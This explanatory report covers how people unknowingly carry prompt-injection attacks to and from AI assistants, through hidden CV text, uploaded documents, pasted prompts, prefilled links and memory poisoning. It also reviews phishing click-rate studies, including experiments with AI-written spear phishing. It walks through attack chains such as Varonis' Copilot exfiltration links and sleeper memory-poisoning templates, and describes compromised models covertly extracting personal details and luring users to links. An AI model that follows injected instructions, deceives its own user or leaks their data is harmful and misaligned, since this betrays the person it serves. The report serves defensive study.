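# How people unknowingly carry attacks to and from AI systems

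## What does it mean to carry an attack to or from an AI system without knowing it?

People who use AI systems can carry attacks into and out of them without knowing it. For example, a recruiter uploads an applicant's CV to an AI assistant and asks whether the applicant meets the requirements for a job. The CV contains an instruction to approve the applicant for interview, written in white text on a white page so that the recruiter cannot see it. The assistant processes the instruction along with the rest of the file and follows it. It reports a strong match, and the recruiter books the interview. The applicant never had access to the assistant, but the recruiter delivered the instruction by uploading the CV.

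Hidden text in CVs is no longer rare. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a recruiter who found a hidden line only because he had turned all of a CV's text black before reviewing it. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scanned with a new AI system, while the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of applications contained AI prompts or similar tricks. Neither figure measures how often an assistant followed the text.

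The recruiter in this example is a courier, a person who passes harmful content to or from an AI system without knowing what the content does. The payload is the part of the message that carries out the attack. In the CV it is the white line, but it can also be a link or a command.

### Basic terms

A language model, the core of chatbots and assistants, is an AI system that reads text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a browser or a terminal, to carry out tasks over many steps. A manipulated chatbot mostly produces a bad answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, but a manipulated agent can take the harmful action itself.

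Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text from a third party that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give. Usage is not quite settled, as a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the user writes the hostile instructions, often to get round the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, file or email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the early statement of the indirect form and pointed out that people had previously assumed that whoever attacked a model was also the one typing to it.

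Social engineering means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them. NIST's glossary definitions of *social engineering* centre on tricking someone into giving up information such as a password, but the same methods can get people to run a program or approve a payment. Phishing is social engineering by message. In the typical case NIST describes, an attacker uses a fraudulent email or website to pose as a reputable business or person. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) also treats prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, aimed at the AI. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't explain why a system that can say what phishing is would follow an order it found in a stranger's CV.

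### Why a model can mistake material for orders

The answer starts with how an application builds the model's input. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, set it out in a few symbols. A program called a parser extracts the text T from an uploaded document. The application then joins three things end to end:

X = s || q || T

Here, s is the system's standing instructions, which the developer wrote, q is the user's request, and || means "followed by". The model receives X and answers from all of it. The attacker can't change s or q and has no access to the model, but wrote the document, which is part of X. Common parsers also extract text that is white, tiny or hidden under another layer of the page, so the model receives text that the person doesn't see.

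The attack text does not have to be hidden. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a single readable instruction in the middle of a Word document, uploaded it to seven AI services through their normal web pages, and asked for something generic such as a summary. They tried four instructions: refuse the task, output an unrelated sentence, send the user to another website, or disparage the document. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two, Perplexity followed one, and Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o followed none. The total of 15 successes in 28 combinations is rough because Kimi's answers varied between identical trials. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Joining the document to the user's request makes it possible for a model to confuse the two, but training can make this less frequent, so the two clean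 results matter as much as the three bad ones.

It is doubtful that anything can rule out prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database can never interpret the contents of the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C concludes that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an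 outsider can always try to use, and should limit what it can do.

The formula X = s || q || T may be too simple, because modern systems label each part of the input as system text, user text, the model's own reasoning or tool output, and developers train models to give these parts different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models represent those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the label itself.

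They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. With the correct labels in place, the probe rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The figure was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the labels. This was only one conversation, but the same pattern appeared in other models, and it had practical consequences. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. So the model does not reliably go by the labels, and an attacker can imitate a style.

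Couriers make this worse in a way that better labelling would not fix. When a person pastes a stranger's text into the chat box, it becomes part of the user's message. It would be labelled as user text even though someone else wrote it, so even a model that tracked labels perfectly would give it the user's authority.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models once often followed crude injections, such as plain instructions that someone had edited into a Wikipedia page, but that newer models do so less and attackers have responded by borrowing from social engineering. One example from 2025 was a polite follow-up email about staff restructuring, with the harmful request listed among routine action items. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Such an attack is also harder for people to recognise, because it resembles ordinary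 office mail.

### Two directions and the loop between them

A courier carries an attack to an AI system by giving it text that contains a payload, as the recruiter does by uploading a file. Greshake and colleagues described two other routes, which they called "user-driven injections". A website can add an instruction to the text a visitor copies, so that the visitor pastes more than they selected. A post can also invite people to try an amusing prompt written in a language they do not read.

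A person can unknowingly carry an attack from an AI system when the model is already following an attacker's instructions. The attack is in the model's answer, and the person carries it further by clicking a link, giving up information, or repeating a false claim to someone else. Greshake and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mock applications and with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. In one session, the chatbot was secretly instructed to learn the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but not how to persuade. When the user asked about the next day's weather, the chatbot answered, then asked about their plans for the day and their work. The user claimed to be a journalist, and it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Later it pressed them to follow a link. Because a researcher played the user, the session shows what a compromised model can write but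 not how many people would go along with it.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) uses the term "agent-mediated deception" for attacks that compromise an AI agent and then use it to mislead its own user. It argues that these attacks differ in kind from phishing. A phishing email arrives uninvited, so the recipient has some reason to be wary. A person who has given an agent a task is waiting for the result, and is now thinking about whether the task is done rather than whether the result is safe. This plausibly lowers their guard, but that psychological claim needs its own evidence.

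The same person can unknowingly carry an attack into an AI system and carry the stolen information out. Lian and colleagues showed how with Grok 3. A user had typed a password earlier in the conversation and then uploaded a document that contained a planted instruction. The model put the password into a web address and recommended the link as a source of more complete information. Uploading a document and clicking a link are both normal things to do, but if the user had clicked this link, they would have sent their password to whoever ran the site.

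Loops can also extend over time or run through several people. Greshake and colleagues gave a test assistant a memory, had it store part of an injection there, and then reset the assistant. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injection took effect again. They also built a mock email assistant that forwarded an injection to everyone in the address book. Without such automation, people can do the forwarding themselves, as when someone sends a manipulated summary to a colleague who pastes it into another assistant.

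### Who counts as a courier

Three conditions together make someone a courier:

1. They have access or trust that the attacker lacks. The applicant cannot log in to the recruiter's assistant. In the other direction, a stranger's link in an email may go unopened, while the same link from a colleague, or from one's own assistant, comes with a recommendation.
2. They cannot see the payload, or they can see it and cannot judge it. White text meets this condition, but so does a sentence on page 30 of a contract, a prompt in an unfamiliar language, or a line of code shown to someone who does not program.
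3. They have their own reason to pass it on. The recruiter wants to get through a pile of CVs. A scientist who gives a submitted paper to a chatbot wants to finish a review, a habit that some conferences have tested by hiding instructions in papers. The attacker does not have to create a motive, only to find a task that people are already doing.

The third condition explains why general advice to be careful is of limited use, since the courier is usually doing what makes sense for the task.

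A courier is someone an attack had to pass through to reach its destination. Someone who types a bank password into a fake login page is a victim but not a courier, because the attack did not pass through them to or from an AI system. A courier is often also a victim. NIST points out that in many indirect injections, the person harmed is the model's own user.

A user who attacks a model on purpose is not a courier either, since that user knows what the text is for. An applicant who types an instruction in white text into a CV is therefore an attacker. But Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* notes that some applicants may have unknowingly used templates that already contained hidden text. Such an applicant is a courier, and so is the recruiter who uploads the CV next. The recruiter could not tell from the file alone whether the applicant knew about the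 hidden text.

Some attacks need no human step. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) deals with web agents, which retrieve pages themselves and can act on what the pages contain. Similarly, an email assistant may read an incoming message and send private data in reply. In both cases, the user set the task but never handled the harmful text. However, some agents send a confirmation request, which asks the user to approve an action before the AI takes it. A user who approves an action they cannot judge becomes a courier for the attack.

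People unknowingly carried attacks before language models existed. In April 2015, for *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a university campus. People opened files on 135 of them (45%), the first within six minutes. Of those who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner. Their behaviour partly supports this. People opened 29% of the drives labelled with a return address, against 45% of the unlabelled ones, but a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.10), and nearly half of the finders looked at the holiday photos first. A second precedent is self-XSS, where an attacker persuades people to paste harmful code into their own browser, as Google's *What are self-XSS attacks?* explains. The Register (2014) reported a version on Facebook that promised to reveal friends' passwords. The code instead took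 actions through the account of whoever pasted it and, according to Symantec, tagged that person's friends in the original post, so each victim advertised the scam to their friends. These people were hardly innocent, since they thought they were breaking into a friend's account, but they did not know what the code did. ClickFix also gets people to paste something harmful, in this case a command that they believe will fix a problem the attack has faked.

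## How often do people fall for phishing, and has AI changed that?

Phishing gives the best available baseline for how often people act on a harmful message, because many employers test their staff with simulated phishing. In three large studies, people clicked the link in about 6% to 13% of simulated messages, though the rate for individual messages ranged from under 2% to over 30%. AI has cut the cost of writing a message for one specific person to a few cents. There is much less evidence that AI-written messages persuade people better than those written by a skilled human.

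### How a phishing study works

An employer or research team sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing message, and software records who clicks the link. Some studies also record who then types a password into the linked page. To find out what causes a click, researchers randomly assign people to groups that differ in one respect, such as the wording of the message. One group, the control, gets the ordinary version or no treatment.

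Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. In each round, every employee received one message from a pool of ten. Most groups saw a training page if they clicked, while the control group saw only an error message. The team excluded inactive accounts, which produce no clicks, and clicks from Microsoft's automatic link scanner. The hospital's mail filter was set to let the messages through, so the results describe only phishing that reaches an inbox, which is part of what attackers send.

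Training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The lure, meaning the story the message tells, mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.82% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.80%. A message on a similar topic, enrolling for staff benefits, fooled 7.62%. Click rates therefore depend on the message as much as on the people, so it makes little sense to compare the rates of organisations that used different lures.

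How often people click also depends on their job. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight messages each to 14,733 employees of one company over 15 months. People who used a single specialised program all day, such as shop staff at a till, clicked more than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer at work. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most. Men and women did not differ once the analysis accounted for their jobs. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulated emails at 36 organisations, also found large differences between industries.

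The channel may also matter. Verizon (2026) reports that simulated attacks by phone call or text message had a 40% higher median click rate than those by email. The medians were only 2% for phone and text and 1.4% for email, according to *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an announcement in Help Net Security from a firm that sells phishing simulations and supplied some of the data.

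People who click on a phishing link don't always go on to enter a password. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated emails to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People clicked in 12.47% of cases, but entered a password in only 2.99% of the cases where the fake page asked for one. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, the two figures were much closer. People clicked on 5.67% of the messages and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, on 4.14%.

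The 5.67% click rate is probably too low as a baseline, because two thirds of the participants saw a warning above each simulated message. The third who saw no warning made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks, or about 10% of the messages they received, which is close to the rates at the university and the hospital system.

### From one message to a whole organisation

An attacker often needs only one person to click. Suppose that each of n people receives one message, and that each clicks with probability p. The chance that a given person does not click is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one click is therefore:

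1 − (1 − p)^n

With click rates from the studies above, this gives:

| Chance of a click per message | 10 people | 50 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82% (weakest lure in Ho and colleagues) | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 5.67% (average in Lain and colleagues) | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 12.47% (average in Hydari and colleagues) | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even the weakest lure is more likely than not to get a click once 38 people have received it. The formula assumes that people click independently. In practice, someone who notices the attack can warn colleagues, or the IT department can delete the message from everyone's inbox, so the true figures will be somewhat lower.

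The same formula can describe one person who receives n messages over time, but its assumption is less accurate in this case. With p = 5.67% and eight messages, it predicts that 37.3% of people will click at least once. Lain and colleagues observed 32.1%. At UC San Diego Health, the average click rate was nearly 13%, so the formula predicts that about two thirds of employees would click at least once over the eight rounds. The actual share was 56%, up from 9.7% after the first round.

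The predictions are too high because some people click often and others hardly ever, so repeated messages partly catch the same people again. Hydari and colleagues found that staff who had clicked on one message clicked on the next in 20.04% of cases, compared with 9.25% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. Still, more than half of the hospital system's staff clicked at some point, many of them after ignoring several messages, so an employer could not simply identify and watch a small, fixed group of clickers.

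### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers automated personalized phishing before chatbots existed. In 2018, Seymour and Tully used older machine-learning methods to pick promising targets on social media and write messages about topics those people posted about. Between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which models the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

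That study also relies on a figure of 54% for modern language models, which comes from a small experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) first reported it, and the journal version is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Spear phishing means phishing tailored to the recipient. The team recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and divided them at random into four groups:

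- The control group received an ordinary spam email, toned down until mail programs accepted it. 12% clicked.
- A second group received an email by human experts, in which a distinguished researcher seemed to offer a place on a project. 54% clicked.
- For a third group, one model searched the web for each person and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a personal email. 54% clicked.
- The fourth group received emails made in the same way, but people could correct them first. 56% clicked.

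The groups had only about 25 members each, too few to show whether the AI was equal to the experts, better or worse. A 95% confidence interval around the 54% for the automated emails runs from roughly 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked. This leaves about five clicks among the other 13 people, or 38%.

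The jump from 12% in the control group to 54% with the AI emails may be due to the personal content and not to who wrote it, because the AI emails mentioned the recipient's own work and the control group's spam email did not. The recipients' explanations suggest this too. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups included the personal details as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

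A 2025 test with older people found a much lower rate. Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to test nine phishing emails written by five chatbots on 108 senior volunteers in the United States (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*). According to Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, each person received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people clicked. That is 4.5% per email and 11% per person, about what the formula above gives for two or three attempts.

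These emails were not personalized like the 2024 ones; one offered free coffee at a charity event. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that chatbots will write phishing emails that work on some people, but not whether those emails work better than ones written by humans.

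*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on personalised AI phishing so far. It tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. For some of them, software started with only an email address, searched the web, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. A senior phishing researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to read about each and two minutes to write. Everyone else received either a generic password message written by people or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

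The researcher's personal emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, and the AI's personal emails from 10.0%. The generic emails got 4.1% when people had written them and 3.7% when AI had. (The 10.0% counts all messages sent, while the other rates count only those delivered. On the same basis it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because the groups contained different kinds of people. Only staff with some public information online could receive a personal email, while most of those who received a generic one had none. The team did send generic emails to a few hundred people with public information, as a check, and their click rates were higher:

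| Public information about the recipient | Personal, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The generic rates in the first three rows average about 6%, so on a like-for-like comparison the personal emails did less than twice as well. Oddly, they made almost no difference for people with a lot of public information, possibly because the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when given more material. Each of these check groups had only about 100 members, so a few more or fewer clicks would change the results noticeably.

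Other features of the experiment may have made the AI-written emails less successful. The staff had received a notice about phishing training a week before the first emails, which probably made them more suspicious. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The researcher's 24.2% shows that the same public information can be used to write much more convincing emails, but nobody has yet tested at this scale how close a current leading model would come to that rate.

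### What AI changes

The clearest change is that AI has made targeted phishing emails faster and cheaper to produce. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write the email by hand, while their automated system did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents per email. Their software took 45 seconds per email, compared with seven minutes for the researcher, and could work on many at once.

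Heiding and colleagues calculate an attacker's average income per message as m × p × q, where m is the money from one successful attack, p is the chance of a click and q is the chance that a click leads to money. With their estimates of $136 for m and 2.35% for q, and a click rate of 54%, this comes to about $1.73. In their model, an expert's email takes half an hour of work, worth about $17 at the average US wage, so the expert loses money on average. An automated email costs five cents and takes about a minute of someone's time.

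The estimate of q is weak because it comes from ordinary online marketing, and the model leaves out the work of turning a click into money. But even at the 10% that Czybik and colleagues measured, a message would earn about 32 cents and cost three cents to produce, so the advantage does not depend on the doubtful 54%.

The second change is in how attackers research their targets. This research used to take up most of the time needed to prepare a personal message, so attackers kept such messages for valuable targets. The 2024 system found accurate and sufficient information for 88% of its targets, although the participants had stated where they studied or worked and in what field. In the German experiment, an email address alone was enough to find some information about just over half of the staff.

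Better language seems to matter less than people often assume. AI removes the spelling mistakes that once gave phishing away, and it can write in languages the attacker doesn't know. Yet when neither email was personal, the German staff clicked on the AI's version no more often than on the human one. Making emails relevant to the recipient has increased clicks more consistently, even without AI. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) ran three simulated attacks on about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution, and personal wording drew more clicks there as well. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were (a correlation of −0.49), but the study collected ratings, not clicks.

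AI's ability to reply to recipients could be the most important change, and it is the least studied. A model can answer a wary recipient's questions and keep up a friendly exchange for weeks, which used to require a person for each victim. Heiding and Lermen warn about this but did not test it. All the experiments above measured the response to a single email.

AI has raised the success rate in the sense that someone who would once have received only a generic email can now receive a personal one, and is perhaps one and a half to three times as likely to click. In the one large test, AI did worse than a skilled researcher who spent a few minutes on each email. But the researcher's 100 emails took nearly 12 hours and got 24 clicks, while the AI reached 3,310 people and got 330.

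How much the higher rate helps an attacker depends on the number of targets. In a group of 20 people, going from 4.1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one click from 57% to 88%. In a group of 100, the chance is already over 98% at the lower rate. Personal messages therefore increase the danger most for small organisations and for particular individuals, such as the one employee who can approve payments.

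Official figures cannot show how often people fall for phishing, or whether AI has changed that, because they count reported crimes and not attempts. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than about any other crime. Yet phishing is not among the FBI's ten costliest crime types, which investment fraud leads with $8.6 billion. One likely reason is that phishing is often only the first step, and the loss is recorded under the crime that followed.

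For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 4% of all reported losses, and it includes losses from scams that used faked voices and videos. The FBI says the true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email.

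### What carries over to couriers

The same arithmetic applies to couriers. If a company's employees upload thousands of outside documents to AI assistants, an attack that works once in a hundred uploads will probably work somewhere. But for a courier, p is the chance that someone gives the hidden instruction to the assistant, the assistant follows it and, unless it can act alone, a person acts on the result. A better model can therefore lower p even if people are no more careful.

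Relevance should matter for couriers too. The most successful lures at the hospital system were about vacation and dress codes, which employees expect to hear about at work. The material a courier carries is relevant almost by definition, because it belongs to a task the courier is already doing.

Phishing click rates do not carry over to answers from AI assistants. Phishing arrives unasked, and much of the protection against it comes from people never looking at it. In the campaigns where Hydari and colleagues could track opens, staff opened only 35% of the messages, so many of those who "passed" the test had not judged the message at all. But someone who asks an assistant a question will nearly always read the answer.

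The cues also differ. In the 2024 experiment, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion, but an assistant's answer comes from a tool that the user chose and may have relied on for months. When a person carries an attack to an AI system, there may be no cue at all, because a CV with white text does not ask the recruiter to click on anything or give anything away. Someone good at spotting phishing could upload it without making any mistake that a phishing test would measure.

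The phishing studies therefore cannot show how often people catch an attack that comes through their own assistant. To measure that, researchers have to put the harmful text in an answer that participants asked for.

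## How do people bring hidden instructions into an AI system?

People bring hidden instructions into AI systems mainly by uploading files, pasting text and clicking links that open an assistant with a request already written. Any of these can also leave a false note in the assistant's memory, where it affects later conversations. Most of the evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test accounts. Outside the laboratory, job applicants have put hidden text in their CVs, and companies have put promotional instructions in links. How often these attacks succeed depends on the model and on how persistent the attacker is. In a large public competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

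### Uploaded files

Lian and colleagues planted instructions in Word documents and uploaded them to seven AI services. They assume an attacker who never interacts with the assistant. The attacker prepares a document, and an unsuspecting user gets it in an ordinary way, such as from a shared folder, a public website or a colleague. The planted instruction is a readable sentence in the middle of the text that looks like a heading, a comment or a system notice.

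The courier sees a normal document and asks for a summary. The model receives that request along with the document's full text, including the planted sentence. Some of the possible results are much easier to notice than others. An unrelated remark about the weather is obviously wrong. A refusal that cites a problem with the file's format is more believable, because files do sometimes fail to load. A summary that calls a good document outdated is the hardest to notice, because it looks like an ordinary summary.

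The attack that was hardest to notice also worked most often. Five of the seven services disparaged the document, four sent the user to another website, and three gave the false error message or the unrelated sentence. With only seven services, the difference between five and three could be chance. Another plausible explanation is that a model can disparage a document while still summarising it, so it can follow the attacker's instruction without abandoning the user's request.

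These tests are demonstrations in which the researchers played both attacker and courier. Recruiters have found hidden text in CVs, which shows that people also use this route in practice.

### Copied text and shared prompts

When someone copies an article from a web page, the browser also copies any sentence hidden between the paragraphs in white or tiny letters. The data security company Varonis built a page like this for its report *CoSnitch* (2026). The page showed an article about cloud security and contained an instruction in white letters one pixel high. The researchers gave the page's address to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and asked for a summary. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also followed the instruction, which changed its memory. Copilot fetched the page itself in this test, but a person who copied the whole article could pick up the same instruction.

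Pasting usually removes formatting, so the white sentence becomes ordinary text in the chat box. A courier who reread the paste before sending it would find the instruction, but few people are likely to do that with a long article. Even rereading would not reveal an instruction written in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that don't show on the screen. The courier can't see them in the original or in the chat box, but the application still receives their numbers. The application can strip them out before they reach the model, so whether the trick works depends on the product.

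People share long prompts online for tasks such as planning a trip or improving a CV, and users who paste one want the model to follow it. An attacker can add a line in the middle without disguising it, because the user may skim past it. As with any pasted text, the model receives all of it as the user's own message. Microsoft lists pasted prompts among the ways to tamper with an assistant's memory and advises people to look for phrases such as "from now on", but it describes no actual cases. The danger of copied text is easy to demonstrate, but there is little evidence of how often attackers use it.

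### Links that open an assistant with a request already written

Many assistants accept a request written into a link. When someone opens the link, the request appears in the chat box as if they had typed it. Websites use this for "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page. Because the website writes the request, it can also add instructions the visitor did not ask for.

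In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding prompts in links to AI assistants to advertise themselves. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed such links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. A typical prompt asked for a summary and then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts tried to put passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. All the companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. They didn't need much skill, because free software and website plugins can generate buttons that contain these links.

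Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning" and compares it to the tricks that websites use to climb search rankings. The visitor clicks the button and gets a summary. If they ask the assistant weeks later which product to buy, it may favour the company that wrote the button. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider based on such advice.

The study counted attempts and did not confirm any effect on users. It does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in Copilot. But the study looked at links in email, so it probably missed many buttons that exist only on websites.

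Varonis found three ways to steal data through links to versions of Copilot, and Microsoft has since fixed all three. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Opening the link filled in a prompt and submitted it. Copilot then sent information about the user to the researchers' server by including it in a web address that it fetched. A safeguard removed secrets from such addresses, but only on the first request, so a repeated request got through. The server replied with further instructions to send the user's location and a summary of their last conversation, so no one could have told from the original link what the attacker would eventually take. The theft continued even after the user closed the chat.

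Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can search a company's email, calendars and files. A link made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Copilot had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image, which sent the subject line out. Subject lines can be valuable because some contain login codes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

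For CoSnitch, the researchers returned to Copilot Personal. An ordinary link only filled the chat box with a prompt, and the user still had to press Enter. When the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not submit a prompt by itself, its explanations included an undocumented setting that was supposed to be disabled. They added the setting to a link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened. In a test with a connected Gmail account, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026.

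Varonis confirmed that CoSnitch could have serious effects but saw no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Microsoft observed real use of links that carry hidden instructions, but did not confirm any effects.

The common phishing advice to check where a link leads offers little protection here, because these links led to genuine Microsoft sites. The Next Web notes that filters for suspicious addresses were also unlikely to flag SearchLeak. If the link only fills the chat box, a careful person can still read the request before sending it, but if the link also submits the request, the person can only decide whether to click.

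The model is also poorly placed to resist an attacker's instructions that arrive through a link, because they carry the user's authority, as pasted instructions do. Training a model to ignore instructions in files and web pages probably helps much less against these attacks.

### Assistant memory

An instruction saved in an assistant's memory can remain after the conversation ends. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of this attack called sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker prepares a document that makes the assistant store a false note about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address. The user asks for help with the document and sees nothing unusual. The note has no effect until a later request makes it relevant.

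The study describes this with two formulas. Let M be the notes already in memory and U the user's message, including any attached document. A memory writer W decides what to store, which gives a new set of notes:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation, the user sends a new message, U′. A retrieval system R picks the notes that seem relevant, and the model G uses them to write its answer, y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

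The attacker controls only the document in the user's earlier message, which is no longer present when the user sends a later one. For the attack to succeed, the system must store the false note, retrieve it for the later message, and act on it.

To find a wording that worked, the team had one language model propose attack texts and another explain why they failed. This produced a template that could carry any false note in any document. The team tested it on 700 combinations of document and note, using sources such as news articles, legal filings and code. The note was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 of them and what an agent did in the other 200.

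| Model | Stored a note about conversation | Stored a note about actions | Used a note in conversation | Used a note when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

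The storage rates are for assistants that manage their own memory. The rates were lower when a separate program decided what to store. For notes about conversation, they fell to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% for GPT-5.5. The last two columns show how often the model used an already retrieved note when the user's request was on a related subject.

For related requests, the system retrieved the false note 90% to 98% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a rough chance that the whole attack works, which is about 40% (0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and notes about conversation. The study's own end-to-end rates for related requests ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. For unrelated requests, they never exceeded 5%, so a user could have many normal conversations before the note had any effect, and would have little reason to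 connect a strange answer with a document from weeks before.

False notes worked best when they looked like useful background, because the model could use them and still do what the user had asked. Notes with a commercial aim were among the easiest to plant, while notes meant to steal data tended to be harder. This suggests that the advertisers in Microsoft's study have chosen one of the easier goals, although they use links rather than documents.

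The high storage rates depend partly on the polished template. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, a fake user review at the end of the document. For notes about conversation, it worked in 3.0% of cases on GPT-5.4, 4.2% on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it worked in 62% to 79% of cases on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek, so an attacker would not have needed much skill against those models. The software around the model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false notes when the team ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

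The team also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites. The false note got into memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. These rates are high partly because the team picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the attack works on real products, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed. The researchers did not look for real victims.

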